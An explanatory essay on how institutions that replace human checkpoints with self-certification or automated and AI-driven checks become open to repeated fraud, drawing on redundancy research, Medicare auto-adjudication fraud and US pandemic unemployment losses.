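# How removing human checks for efficiency leaves institutions open to exploitation

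## What a human checkpoint does and why institutions remove it

A human checkpoint is a step in a procedure where a person must review a case before it can proceed, and can stop it. Benefit offices, banks, employers and online platforms have long relied on these checkpoints to keep out false claims and impostors. Checkpoints are slow and cost wages, so many institutions have replaced them with automated checks, the applicant's own word or, more recently, AI systems that handle a request from start to finish. These changes usually save time and money, and often benefit honest applicants too. Some also let fraud in, because the people who were removed had been stopping it in ways nobody had written down.

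A clerk at the counter of a benefits office is an ordinary example of a human checkpoint. Her written task may be only to check that the claimant's papers are complete and enter the claim, but in practice she does much more. She compares the claim with the facts in front of her, and questions a man who says he lives alone if his tenancy agreement has two names on it. She confirms that the person at the counter is the person on the identity card. She notices things the form doesn't ask about, such as a claimant who glances at a companion before each answer, or the fourth tenancy agreement that week in the same handwriting. At fifteen minutes a case, she sees about thirty people a day, which limits how quickly a gang with a thousand stolen identities can file claims. Her presence also deters fraud, since many people who would type a lie won't tell it to someone's face. Her signature on the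 file lets a manager or a court trace the decision to a person, and she can refuse an instruction she believes is unlawful.

An engineer who builds a replacement for the clerk from the job description will reproduce the document check, and may well improve it. The rest of what the clerk does is lost without anyone deciding to drop it. The limit on how many claims a clerk can process in a day is the easiest part to overlook, because everyone in the office, including the clerk, sees it as a defect. It makes honest people wait, and some who are entitled to help give up, but it also prevents anyone from putting ten thousand false claims through one counter overnight.

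Removing the clerk may leave an exploitable gap, meaning a weakness that someone can find and use deliberately and repeatedly. If an office accepts photographs of payslips and never telephones the employer, a person who gets one doctored payslip through can send another next week and can sell the method to others. Most faults in an office are of a different kind. A clerk who types 1,500 for 1,050 makes a random error that nobody could have planned to gain from. A clerk who asks claimants with foreign surnames for extra papers is biased, which is systematic and unjust, but the claimants she favours did nothing to cause it. An office that demands the same certificate twice is wasteful, but the second copy gives no one a way to steal. A bias can become an exploitable gap, however, if an impostor learns that clerks wave through people in good suits and wears one to get past them.

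In computer security, a system's attack surface is the set of all points where an outsider can try to make it do something it should not. The benefits office's attack surface includes the counter, the post room, the telephone line and the web form. Closing the counter shrinks the attack surface in one respect, because outsiders can no longer charm or bribe a clerk there. But it also moves every claim to the remaining channels, where a claimant can try again with almost no effort.

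### Why a working check looks like waste

Suppose that ten clerks cost an office £400,000 a year and catch false claims worth £60,000. A manager who compares the two figures will conclude that the office loses £340,000 a year on the check. That calculation omits the false claims that people never made because the clerks were there, which no ledger records. Those might be worth £50,000 or £5 million, and the office can hardly find out except by removing the clerks, in one branch or in all of them. The same uncertainty can protect a useless check, because its defenders can always point to losses that nobody can count. But in budget meetings, a known saving on salaries tends to outweigh a guess about prevented losses.

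Governments are under heavy pressure to cut procedure. The OECD's *Diagnostic trends and challenges in regulatory simplification and burden reduction* found in a 2025 survey that 91% of responding governments had launched measures to reduce administrative burdens since 2022. Many of those burdens should be removed, but the survey counts measures without distinguishing those that remove a pointless form from those that remove a step that was keeping someone out.

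The classic defence of parts that appear to add nothing is *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, a 1969 article by the American political scientist Martin Landau. It opens with an emergency landing he had lived through, in which the pilot used other features of the aircraft to make up for a faulty rudder. Landau called a commercial airliner "a very redundant system" and credited its reliability to that redundancy. He thought public offices should follow its example, at a time when reformers treated any overlap between them as waste.

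His argument rests on a result of the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed that unreliable parts can make up a reliable whole. If two independent checks each miss a tenth of false claims, only one false claim in a hundred gets past both. A third such check reduces that to one in a thousand, and *n* independent checks that each miss a share *p* will together miss *p*ⁿ. Landau wrote that it takes "only arithmetic increases in redundancy to yield geometric increases in reliability", in a passage reprinted in *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a post on the defence procurement blog Acquisition Talk. The post also gives the opposite case, in which a process of 100 steps with no backup, each 99% reliable, succeeds from end to end only 36.6% of the time.

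Landau also argued that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" cannot detect its own errors (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, 2021). Detecting an error takes two accounts of the same thing to compare. An office that has both a claimant's statement and a clerk's observation can look again when they disagree. Without the clerk's observation, true and false claims look the same in the records, so an absence of detected fraud is only weak evidence that there is little fraud.

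Two decades later Landau and Chisholm (1988), in *The arrogance of optimism*, turned this into an attack on efficiency as a goal of management. They argued that running a task with the fewest possible people and machines removes protective redundancy and makes the organisation "error-intolerant", so that one failure can endanger the whole. Chrysler, for example, had set up an assembly line that kept no stock of parts. Soon afterwards a strike idled 21,000 workers at plants that were not on strike and cost the company tens of millions of dollars. Their main case was NASA, which ran parallel designs and independent tests during the Apollo programme and had a unit outside the line of command review every launch decision. For the space shuttle, NASA cut testing and dropped backups to stay within budget, and they said this change "virtually guaranteed" the loss of Challenger in 1986.

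That verdict is stronger than the evidence for it. Apollo lost three astronauts to a fire on the ground in 1967 despite its redundancy, and comparing two programmes cannot show how many lean organisations avoid disaster. Landau and Chisholm also accepted that spending on reliability has a theoretical optimum, beyond which more is not worth the cost. They are still right that a manager should find out whether an organisation does its job before asking whether it could do the job for less.

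Neither article explains why sensible people would remove such protection, but *Risk management in a dynamic society*, by the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997), offers a mechanism. Rasmussen pictured daily work as movement inside a space with three boundaries, which mark where the organisation goes bankrupt, where the workload becomes unbearable and where the work stops being safe. Staff constantly try small variations in how they work, which he likened to the random motion of gas molecules. But managers push away from the financial boundary and workers drift away from the workload boundary, so the work moves towards the safety boundary without anyone having to choose that.

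Layers of protection make the drift harder to see. Rasmussen noted that in a system with several defences, a breach of one "has no immediate, visible effect", because the others still hold. Each department can therefore drop its own precaution and observe that nothing happened. His example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. The people responsible for its design, cargo, passenger numbers, timetable and docking routine had each economised a little, separately, and none of them could see what the others had done. Safety campaigns counter the drift, but in his account they work only while someone keeps up the pressure. He put more hope in making the boundary of safe operation visible to the people who work near it.

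Rasmussen drew his evidence largely from accident reports, which leave out firms that drifted just as far without harm. His model therefore shows how protection can wear away without a bad decision, but not how often this leads to harm. It also concerns accidents, which depend on chance, whereas a thief looks for the missing layer. A gap that might have stayed harmless for years in a shipping company may be exploited within weeks in a benefits office.

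The same pressure acts on single decisions. *The ETTO Principle*, a set of lecture slides by Erik Hollnagel (2013), describes a trade-off between efficiency and thoroughness. People constantly divide their time between preparing an action and carrying it out, and cannot maximise both. Hollnagel lists common excuses for shortcuts, including "Normally OK, no need to check" and "Will be checked by someone else". For organisations, the list includes "Reduce redundancy". One of his examples, from a 1931 safety manual, is a saw operator who lost his thumb because he pushed a board past the blade with his fingers instead of using the stick his employer had provided. He had done this more than 1,500 times in three months without injury, so using the stick seemed a waste of time.

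Hollnagel considers shortcuts normal and necessary, not misconduct. In another of his examples, air traffic controllers can shorten their standard phrases. At a busy airport with 50 arrivals an hour and about 14 radio messages for each, saving one second per message frees more than 11 minutes every hour. Without that time, some aircraft would have to wait. He observes that people judge the trade-off between efficiency and thoroughness by its result, and demand thoroughness only after efficiency has turned out badly. An institution that removes a check may likewise have made a reasonable decision given what it knew. But it rarely learns whether the decision was good because, as Hollnagel adds, successes get little analysis.

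### When a check really is redundant

Some duplication protects nobody. Michael Doran, in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (2011), cites a count by US government auditors of 82 federal programmes to improve teacher quality and 80 to promote economic development. He attributes the duplication to overlapping committees in Congress, which each set up programmes to protect their territory, and says it arose "by accident rather than by design". A second layer may therefore exist because of a turf dispute, and its existence is no evidence that anyone needed it. Procedures inside an office can pile up in the same way. The OECD's *BPA for administrative processes* recommends "sludge audits", in which an office identifies and measures the frictions in its own procedures and removes those that serve no purpose. It warns that digital tools alone rarely remove such frictions and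 can entrench them.

The political scientist Scott Sagan went further and argued that extra protection can do harm. When experts urged the United States to post more guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could backfire. *With safety and security, more can be less*, by the design researcher Don Norman (2004), sets out Sagan's three reasons. First, the layers may share a weakness, as on a DC-10 airliner whose separate hydraulic lines all ran through the part of the fuselage that an accident destroyed. Second, people who feel safer may take greater risks. Third, checkers who know that others will look at the same case may look less carefully. Norman suspects that this last effect was behind the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, because more than 100 reviewers had failed to notice switches that were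 apparently upside down. He adds that the most dedicated workers will defeat any check that keeps them from their work, for instance by propping open a locked door.

These objections apply to the assumption in Landau's arithmetic that checkers make errors independently. Two careful clerks who each miss 10% of false claims will together miss 1% if their errors are independent. If each relies on the other and grows careless, so that each misses 35%, the pair will miss about 12%, which is worse than one careful clerk. If both rely on the same forged identity card, the second clerk's check adds nothing.

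It is less clear how often this happens. In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, a reply to Sagan, Matthew Bunn reported some evidence from interviews with guards that harmful side effects followed tighter security at US nuclear plants, including guards feeling less valued. He also pointed out, as Sagan had conceded, that such arguments are a reason to think carefully about numbers and do not show that more guards bring no benefit. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) added guards to a computer simulation of a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including the shared weakness. The simulation was built on Sagan's own hypotheses, so it can test whether his reasoning is consistent, but it contains no data on how real guards behave.

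The benefits office can therefore learn little about which checks it needs by counting them. A second clerk who rereads the first clerk's file may be dispensable, but a clerk who sees the claimant, when every other step uses only documents, supplies information the office gets nowhere else.

### Four ways to remove a checkpoint

An institution can abolish a checkpoint outright. For example, a benefits office can close its counter and pay claimants based on their own statements, which administrators call self-certification. Everything the clerk did is lost at once, but someone has to make that decision, and critics can see it and argue about it.

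An institution can also postpone the check by paying now and examining the claim later. Honest claimants get their money sooner, and the institution still compares the claim with the facts, but it can no longer stop the payment, so the later review is not a checkpoint as defined above. The institution has to recover money from people who may have given a false name, and the threat of review deters only those who expect to be found.

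Handing the work to software is the most varied of the four. A program that matches each claim against tax records may catch discrepancies that a tired clerk would miss, and it treats the last claim of the day like the first. It has no access to information outside its data, and it will process as many claims as arrive unless a designer adds a limit. Some institutions now go further and use an AI agent, which can take actions such as changing an account or sending a payment as well as give answers. The same system may then judge a request and carry it out without a pause for a person to object.

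Finally, the office can keep the clerk but give her too little time to check each case. Her caseload may rise from thirty a day to a hundred and fifty, which leaves three minutes for each. Or a program may recommend decisions for her to confirm, which adds the risk of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it. She still appears on the organisation chart and signs every file. Rasmussen's drift usually leads here, because nobody has to decide to abolish anything. The work only has to grow faster than the staff over a series of budgets.

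## Why a check with fewer errors can lose more to fraud

Before an office replaces its clerks with software, it will usually ask which makes fewer mistakes. It can test both on old claims that it now knows to be true or false. The results predict future losses only if the people who submit false claims keep behaving as they did before. Software that misses fewer false claims than the clerks in this test may therefore look like a gain in security, as well as a saving, without reducing future losses to fraud.

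Some of those people will be adaptive attackers, who try different inputs, learn which ones pass and repeat them. They can make the more accurate check the more expensive one if three conditions hold: the automated check always gives the same answer to the same input, attackers can try inputs cheaply until one passes, and they can then copy that input as often as they like. A single mistake in the software can then cost the office almost any amount, and the share of old claims that the software misjudged doesn't help predict the loss.

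### A false claim sent many times

Suppose an office receives 10,000 claims a month, of which 200 are false. Its clerks miss 20% of the false claims and pay 40. Software misses 5% and pays 10. Then an attacker finds a false claim that the software always passes, and sends *k* copies of it on top of the usual claims. The software now pays 10 + *k* false claims. If the clerks judge each copy separately and still miss 20%, they pay 40 + 0.2*k*. The software therefore pays more false claims than the clerks once there are 38 copies. At 1,000 copies, it pays 1,010 and the clerks pay 240. A manager who reran the original comparison would still find that the software missed 5% and the clerks 20%, because the old claims do not include the one the attacker found.

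This result assumes that the clerks judge each copy independently, and real clerks may do better or worse than that. A clerk who remembers seeing the same tenancy agreement four times may refuse the fifth and warn her colleagues. If the clerks refuse every copy from the fifth onwards, they pay less than one copy on average, their total stays at about 41, and the software does worse than they do once 31 copies arrive. But if the copies contain something no clerk can detect, such as a perfectly forged bank statement, the clerks pay every copy too, and the software keeps its 30-claim advantage however many arrive.

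The table gives the number of false claims that each kind of check would pay in a month, to the nearest whole claim.

| Check | No copies | 38 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks who judge each copy afresh | 40 | 48 | 240 |
| Clerks who refuse the copy from its fifth appearance | 40 | 41 | 41 |
| Clerks whom the copy always fools | 40 | 78 | 1,040 |
| Software that always passes the copy | 10 | 48 | 1,010 |
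| Software that blocks nine copies in ten | 10 | 14 | 110 |

In general, if the clerks pass a share *q* of the copies, the software loses its advantage after 30/(1 − *q*) copies. That is 60 copies if they pass half and 300 if they pass nine in ten. Variation in how clerks judge the same false claim, both between clerks and in one clerk from day to day, protects the office. Neither a clerk's average error rate nor the software's measures that variation.

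### How US health insurers paid for treatment that never happened

Malcolm Sparrow, a former British police detective who teaches at Harvard, described this kind of copying in American health insurance in the 1990s. Medicare and Medicaid, the public programmes mainly for older and poorer people, were moving from paper claims to "auto-adjudication", in which a computer receives, assesses and pays a claim with no human involved. *Automation Fosters Health Care Fraud* (Sparrow, 1996) explained that the software tested whether the procedure fitted the diagnosis, whether the price was within limits and whether the policy covered the patient. It treated the contents of the claim as true, and no step established whether the patient was ill or had ever met the doctor.

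Fraudsters looked for "canned claims", combinations of diagnosis, procedure and price that always led to payment without human review. Sparrow's 1998 study for the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Department of Justice, describes how they studied the rule book, often more carefully than honest doctors did, and sent in test claims. When a combination paid, they would "ratchet up the volume" and spread the claims across many patients and insurers. Sparrow observed that such fraud works best when the processing works perfectly, because a thief whose claim goes through today wants 10,000 similar ones to go through next week. Quality controls that made the processing more uniform therefore helped the thief.

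Rejecting a false claim can also help the fraudster who submitted it. Sparrow's testimony to the US Senate, *Criminal Prosecution as a Deterrent to Health Care Fraud* (2009), imagined a crook called Billy who buys lists of patients' and doctors' numbers. About one number in a hundred belongs to somebody who is dead, deported or in prison, and Billy doesn't know which. Government auditors had found that Medicare was paying claims that used such numbers, including at least $60 million between 2000 and 2007 for services ordered in the names of dead doctors, and they wanted its computers to reject these claims automatically. Billy would then receive a notice that the patient had died before the treatment, and he could strike the name off his list and go on collecting on the other 99%. Medicare's accuracy would improve by the usual measure, because it would stop paying obviously impossible claims,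 but Billy's fraud would be harder to detect. Sparrow suggested that the schemes behind such claims might be 100 times as large as the claims themselves, though he acknowledged that nobody had evidence of their size.

The National Institute of Justice study also found that fraud was much more likely to be detected once a person looked at a claim. Medical reviewers were employed to decide whether treatments were necessary, but they often noticed fraud too, which Sparrow called "a fortuitous by-product of the fact that they are human". Like much of what the clerk at the benefits counter does, this work was not in their job description. But the reviewers saw only the claims that the software selected, and it seldom selected them for reasons connected with fraud.

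Sparrow drew these conclusions from interviews at eight insurers and fraud units reputed to be among the best in the field. The interviews are good evidence of how the controls worked, but they cannot show how much fraud automation added, because none of the insurers measured fraud before or after. One of his own examples also counts against a simple contrast between people and machines. In 1988 a New York court convicted the director of a medical centre of billing Medicaid for nearly 400,000 visits that never took place. The centre's computers had produced the claims and the medical charts to support them. The scheme ran from 1980 to 1987, before electronic claims were widespread, so an older system with more people in it had also paid computer-generated false claims for years.

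The lack of measurement matters because the figures that did exist could miss fraud backed by false records. Medicare's auditors put overpayments at 14% in their first study and at 6% to 7% in later years, and the Clinton administration presented the fall as proof that it had halved the problem. But the auditors relied on medical records that doctors had posted to them, and assumed those records were truthful. The US tax authority went further in 1994, when it sent criminal investigators to test a random sample of refund claims for a tax credit aimed at low-paid workers. They found that 38.8% of the claims were inflated or wholly unmerited, and classed 19% as outright fraud. The two programmes are too different to compare directly, but only the investigators' method could expose a convincing false claim.

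Sparrow reported in the Los Angeles Times (2011) that computers still judged most health claims without human involvement and sent helpful messages to anyone who made a mistake.

### Whether clerks are harder to predict

Fraudsters can study both clerks and software. People who regularly deal with an office learn which clerks are lenient and which are tired by Friday afternoon, and they can coach others. They can also bribe a clerk, who will then pass every copy as reliably as the software in the example. But at thirty cases a day, a bribed clerk can pass only about 600 claims a month, and she can identify the person who paid her.

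People are also open to deception. *Deepfakes and the AI Arms Race in Bank Cybersecurity* (Barr, 2025), a speech by a governor of the US central bank, describes two fraud attempts that used deepfakes, which are AI-made imitations of a person's face or voice. An employee of the engineering firm Arup reportedly transferred $25 million after a video meeting with a fake finance chief. At Ferrari, an executive exposed a fake chief executive by asking a question that only the real one could have answered. Two anecdotes cannot establish how often staff fall for such tricks, but they illustrate the variation that the worked example relies on, since an attacker who deceives one employee may fail with the next.

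Many AI models produce their answers partly at random, so they may judge the same claim differently on different days. That alone helps little. If a copy passes nine times in ten instead of always, the software's advantage disappears at 43 copies instead of 38. Deliberate randomness is more useful. Sparrow recommended giving every claim some chance of being randomly selected for human review, perhaps as low as 1% but never zero. At 1%, the chance that every copy escapes review is 68% for 38 copies but only 5% for 300, so a large theft will almost certainly reach a reviewer, though a small one will probably succeed. For the office in the example, this means about 100 reviews a month, a tiny part of what the clerks used to do. The reviewer has to contact the patient or the employer, because rereading a well-made false claim reveals nothing, and once the office has found one copy, it has to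 search for the others.

Engineers can also retrain software or change its rules, and a correction applies to every case at once, whereas an office has to retrain its clerks one by one. But somebody must first discover that the false claim is passing. Sparrow argued that thieves learn from automatic rejections what the software can detect, while the insurer's staff learn almost nothing about the thieves. He thought fraudsters could get round any fixed set of controls, "usually in less than a week". He gave no data for that estimate. Speed matters in the example because, if the attacker sends 20 copies a day, the software loses its advantage on the second day and has paid 600 copies after a month.

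Defenders are often slower than that. Barr noted that a company has to review and test a new defence before using it, while a fraudster can fail repeatedly and lose little. AI may put defenders further behind for a time. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported this warning from David Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security. Chismon said that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

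### What an attempt costs

Attackers who use a web form already avoid the trip to a counter and most of the risk, and AI is now removing much of the remaining work. In November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to AI systems. The NCSC found that these tools work faster than unaided attackers, search exhaustively, adapt immediately after each failure and cost little to run at scale. Attackers can now find a forgotten access key in minutes, when it might previously have gone unnoticed for years.

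The NCSC was describing break-ins to computer systems, which differ from false claims, but an attacker looking for a claim that passes also needs to make many attempts and learn from the failures. Evidence on fraud itself supports the same conclusion, though less directly. INTERPOL (2026), the international police organisation, estimated that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional methods, and warned that AI agents can plan and carry out entire fraud campaigns. Profit also depends on how much each victim loses, so the figure doesn't isolate the cost of an attempt.

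Some evidence is encouraging. The NCSC stressed that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. It also described the tools as noisy, meaning easy to detect, although future versions may be stealthier. An office that pays claims may be able to detect similar noise, because someone searching for a claim that passes may leave a trail of refused ones. Banking Dive reported in October 2025 that Barr believed the growing number of firms selling anti-fraud products had brought prices down.

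An office can also make fraud harder to attempt by limiting how many claims one person may submit, delaying its answers or no longer explaining its refusals. Each measure also burdens honest people. Some applicants who entered a wrong date, for example, will never get what they are entitled to unless the office explains why it refused the claim. Sparrow preferred to make refusals dangerous for the fraudster. When a claim names a dead patient, he argued, the insurer should hold every other claim from the same source and investigate the business behind it, because deterrence depends on the chance of being caught as well as on the penalty. Billy would then lose his other 99 claims, but an honest clinic that had mistyped a number would also face an investigation.

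### Finding the copies

Software can compare each claim with every other claim in the office's records. A clerk who handles thirty cases a day will never notice that fifty claimants in fifty towns have given the same bank account, but a program can find this in seconds. The 38-copy result assumes that the software cannot do this. If the software blocks more than 80% of the copies, it passes a smaller share of them than the clerks do, however many the attacker sends.

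Although Sparrow criticised automation, he wanted more software of this kind. Some sham businesses bill heavily for a short time and then vanish. The National Institute of Justice study concluded that the only sure defence against them was to monitor each provider's total billing, and how fast it was growing, before paying. None of the eight sites did this. Insurers also missed some obvious frauds. A Californian pharmacist billed Medicaid for more than 20 prescriptions a day for several patients, and Medicaid paid without question until a tip-off or a whistleblower exposed the fraud. A clerk would probably have questioned those claims, and a simple program written to check for such volumes would probably have flagged them too.

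An attacker who expects a search for duplicate claims will vary them. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI agents will lower the cost of tailoring each attack and can change their methods when they meet a security measure. An agent could give a thousand false claims different names, dates and wording at almost no extra cost, and software that looks for matching text would then find nothing. But the money has to arrive somewhere, and opening a thousand bank accounts takes more effort than inventing a thousand names. Comparing claims is therefore likely to work best on facts that are hard for the attacker to change, some of which an office can confirm with a bank or an employer.

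### When many institutions buy the same check

Fifty offices that each train their own clerks will have different weaknesses, so an attacker has to study each one separately. If all fifty buy the same software, a weakness found in one may work in all of them. The attacker can then send 100 copies of a false claim to each office, adding only 1% to its monthly claims, and collect 5,000 payments. An office that looks for copies only in its own records has much less evidence than someone who could see all fifty. This kind of fraud predates AI. The National Institute of Justice study mentions a scheme, uncovered in early 1998, that sent more than $1 billion in false medical bills to scores of private insurers, in the names of patients and doctors who knew nothing about it.

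Small institutions are especially likely to share a supplier. In American Banker's *Fed's Barr: Core providers need to step up cybersecurity*, Barr noted that smaller banks depend on outside providers for many of their systems. The Bank of England's 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus* report on AI similarly warned that common weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks.

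Buying from different suppliers may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many AI language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they had different designs and came from different companies. If the same is true of fraud checks, offices that each choose the most accurate model on the market will tend to have the same weaknesses. However, multiple-choice tests differ from benefit claims, and two models that make the same accidental error may not both be vulnerable to the same deliberate trick.

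*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google estimated the probability of 568 events, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Some of this correlation would arise among any forecasters, because a surprising event counts as an error for everyone who failed to expect it. The paper suggests overlapping training data and similar training methods and designs as possible causes.

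Shared mistakes can also harm honest people. When one employer's software wrongly rejects an applicant, they can apply elsewhere, but that helps little if other employers' software makes the same mistake. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) connects correlated biases in language models with this kind of exclusion in hiring, which affects some groups more than others.

Sharing a supplier also has advantages. A large provider can afford better defences than a small bank, and can close a gap for all its customers on the same day. It may also be able to compare claims across institutions, which would expose an attacker who sends a few copies to each. These advantages depend on the first victim reporting what happened. Barr urged banks to share more data about fraud, and warned that the results would be only as good as the data they supplied.

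## Benefits paid on the claimant's word

An office that pays on the claimant's word and verifies the claim later can still correct an honest mistake. The claimant gave her real name and address, so the office can deduct what she owes from her next payments. It cannot recover money this way from a thief who applied in a stranger's name, because it has no future payments to the thief to deduct from.

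The United States paid out tens of billions of dollars this way in 2020. When the pandemic closed businesses that spring, Congress passed the CARES Act, which created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) for people whom ordinary unemployment insurance does not cover, such as the self-employed. The states ran the programme with federal money, and the Act required them to accept self-certification. Applicants declared that they had lost work because of COVID-19 and did not have to document their past work or income.

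The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, lists the steps that were dropped in its report *Pandemic Unemployment Assistance*. On an ordinary claim, state staff read the application and any documents, and could question the claimant and the former employer, before approving payment. In the first nine months of Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA), applicants certified their own eligibility, and the state approved the claims and paid. Applicants then certified each week that they still qualified.

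Amy Simon, who had helped to run the Labor Department's employment programmes, described ordinary unemployment insurance to Federal News Network as a "triangle" between the worker, the employer and the state. The former employer matters most for checking a claim because it is an independent channel, meaning a source of confirmation that the claimant does not control. It can confirm who worked there, what they earned and why they left. A self-employed gardener has no employer, so the state could not have made this check even if the law had required it.

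Two other rules made a false claim more profitable. One added a weekly supplement of $600 until the end of July 2020. *COVID-19* (2022), an audit by the Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General, reports that anyone eligible for at least $1 of benefit received the whole supplement. The average PUA benefit was $232 a week, so a typical claimant received $832. The other let states backdate claims to when the applicant said the work had stopped. GAO found one claimant who never completed the identity check but received more than $9,000 before the state rejected the claim after about a month.

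In late December 2020 Congress began requiring claimants to document past work and states to verify identities. According to the White House budget office, as reported by the trade news site MeriTalk, more than 60% of PUA payments were made in 2020. The programme paid about $131 billion, excluding supplements, so roughly $80 billion went out before the law required these checks. Some of that money did pass an identity check, because many states had introduced one on their own.

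### How much was stolen

The best-known estimate, from GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023), put fraud across all the unemployment programmes between April 2020 and May 2023 at $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of the benefits paid. GAO published no separate dollar figure for PUA, but it found higher rates of fraud there than in the other programmes.

GAO made the estimate by examining a sample of payments and projecting the result onto all of them. For PUA, it chose 260 of the 2,540 payments that the Labor Department had sampled. Investigators compared these with death records and a national register of newly hired workers, then read the state's files on the suspicious ones. They counted a payment as fraudulent if the recipient was dead or there were several signs of fraud. Statisticians combined findings like these with a model of claims and economic conditions. The range reflects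 a 95% confidence interval, which allows for the chance that the sample was unusual.

The Labor Department objected that this "likely overestimates the level of fraud", in a letter quoted by Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023). According to The Washington Times (2023), Brent Parton, a senior official at the department, said that GAO had relied too heavily on a small sample and had measured "fraud risk" rather than fraud. GAO replied that it had been cautious and had probably missed some fraud by requiring more than one sign of it.

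A later audit by the Department of Labor OIG gives the department's objection some support. The OIG had 160 claimants with potentially fraudulent claims tested across ten state agencies. They had received $684,475, and the states confirmed 20% of that as fraud, so suspicious claims can't simply be counted as proven fraud. But the states were reviewing their own payments years later and could confirm only what they could still prove, and GAO's test was stricter than a single warning sign. GAO's figure may also be too low, because a thief with a complete stolen identity might have set off no warning.

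The missing documents caused part of this uncertainty. In August 2023 the Labor Department reported that 35.9% of PUA spending was improper, a category that includes honest mistakes and payments without adequate records. RealClearPolicy's *Up To $135 Billion In Pandemic Unemployment Fraud* (2023), an opinion article, divides this into 17.0% that was overpaid, 1.5% that was underpaid, and 17.4% for which the department could not tell whether the payment was right. Landau had argued that detecting an error takes two accounts of the same thing. Three years after it began, the programme still had no usable second account for about a sixth of its spending.

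States reported finding $5.3 billion in fraudulent overpayments by May 2023 and had recovered $1.2 billion. Even by GAO's lowest estimate of the fraud, they had identified about one stolen dollar in twenty and recovered about one in eighty.

### When a later audit deters

A postponed check can still prevent fraud if people expect it to catch them. Suppose a false claim brings a gain *g*. With probability *p* the office catches the claimant, who then has to repay the money and pay a penalty *F* on top. His expected profit is (1 − *p*)*g* − *pF*. This falls to zero or below, so that cheating does not pay, when

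*p* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *F*).

With a gain of $1,000 and a penalty of $9,000, the office has to catch one cheat in ten. If it catches only one in twenty, a false claim earns the cheat $500 on average. If the office always collects the penalty but never recovers the original money, the condition becomes *p* ≥ *g*/*F*, and the office has to catch one in nine.

A bigger gain raises the detection rate needed to deter fraud. Ten weeks of the average PUA benefit came to $2,320, so with the same $9,000 penalty an office would have had to catch about 20% of cheats. The $600 weekly supplement raised the ten-week total to $8,320 and the required rate to 48%. When checks are light, a generous benefit needs much better detection or much heavier penalties than a small one.

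If the claimant used a stolen identity and no penalty can reach him, *F* is zero and the condition is met only if *p* is 1. Even that is not enough if he has already moved the money abroad, because the formula is based on a cheat giving it back when caught. His profit is then *g* whether or not the office discovers the fraud. The office could have saved the money only by blocking the payment, since an audit afterwards would only show how much was lost.

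Much pandemic fraud was of this kind. According to The Washington Times, GAO explained that people who defraud ordinary unemployment insurance usually lie about their own circumstances, whereas in the pandemic criminal groups filed large numbers of claims in other people's names. Within months, the US Secret Service told federal watchdogs that international gangs had filed claims in all 50 states. Some thieves were punished, including one who used stolen identities to file about 250 PUA claims across several states and was sentenced to 75 months in prison and ordered to repay $1.6 million. Thieves within reach of an American court therefore have to weigh the risk of punishment against hundreds of payments.

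The states' record of recovering money fits this account. The Department of Labor OIG's *ETA and State Workforce Agencies Need to Do More to Recover Pandemic* (2025) examined the three main temporary programmes up to September 2022. For PUA, states had recovered 11% of the overpayments they attributed to error and 2% of those they attributed to fraud. The official recovery target for ordinary unemployment insurance is 68%. These percentages cover different programmes and dates from GAO's $1.2 billion, so the two cannot be combined. The auditors said that money lost to fraud with stolen identities was especially hard to recover, because investigators first have to find out who committed the fraud.

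States also had reasons not to try hard to recover the money. Three of the ten that the OIG's auditors examined closely had suspended some collections in 2020 to concentrate on paying people. States also paid for the staff who chased the money but had to hand over what they collected to the federal government (Route Fifty, *Pandemic unemployment insurance fraud could have cost $135B, says government watchdog*, 2023). A plan to pay first and recover later depends on an agency that gains something from the recovery. Republicans in Congress proposed letting states keep a quarter of what they collected.

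When benefits are paid weekly, a late check can still limit the damage. One state began to verify identities in August 2020 but checked only new claims. It kept paying a claim from July for 65 weeks, for a total of more than $13,000. The claim was suspicious because an unusual number of other claims used the same address and the supposed claimant had a steady income in a distant state. Checking old claims as well would not have recovered the money already paid, but it could have stopped most of the later payments.

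### The emergency and the missing check

The emergency may have caused the losses, and the missing check may have made little difference. States received about ten times the usual number of claims. They launched PUA in 38 days on average, while Labor Department officials said that a quick launch of a new benefit would normally take 30 to 48 months. One state was adding the programme to a mainframe from the 1970s. An agency in that position might have paid thousands of thieves even if the law had required documents.

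GAO asked states which checks they had used, and when. Forty-seven states and the District of Columbia answered.

| Check on PUA claims | April 2020 | June 2020 | Highest month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government identity document | 35% | 58% | 85% |
| Outside identity-checking service | 19% | 29% | 79% |
| Shared database for matching claims across states | 48% | 63% | 83% |
| Internet address of the applicant's computer | 48% | 69% | 88% |
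| Data analysis to find unusual claims | 44% | 58% | 92% |

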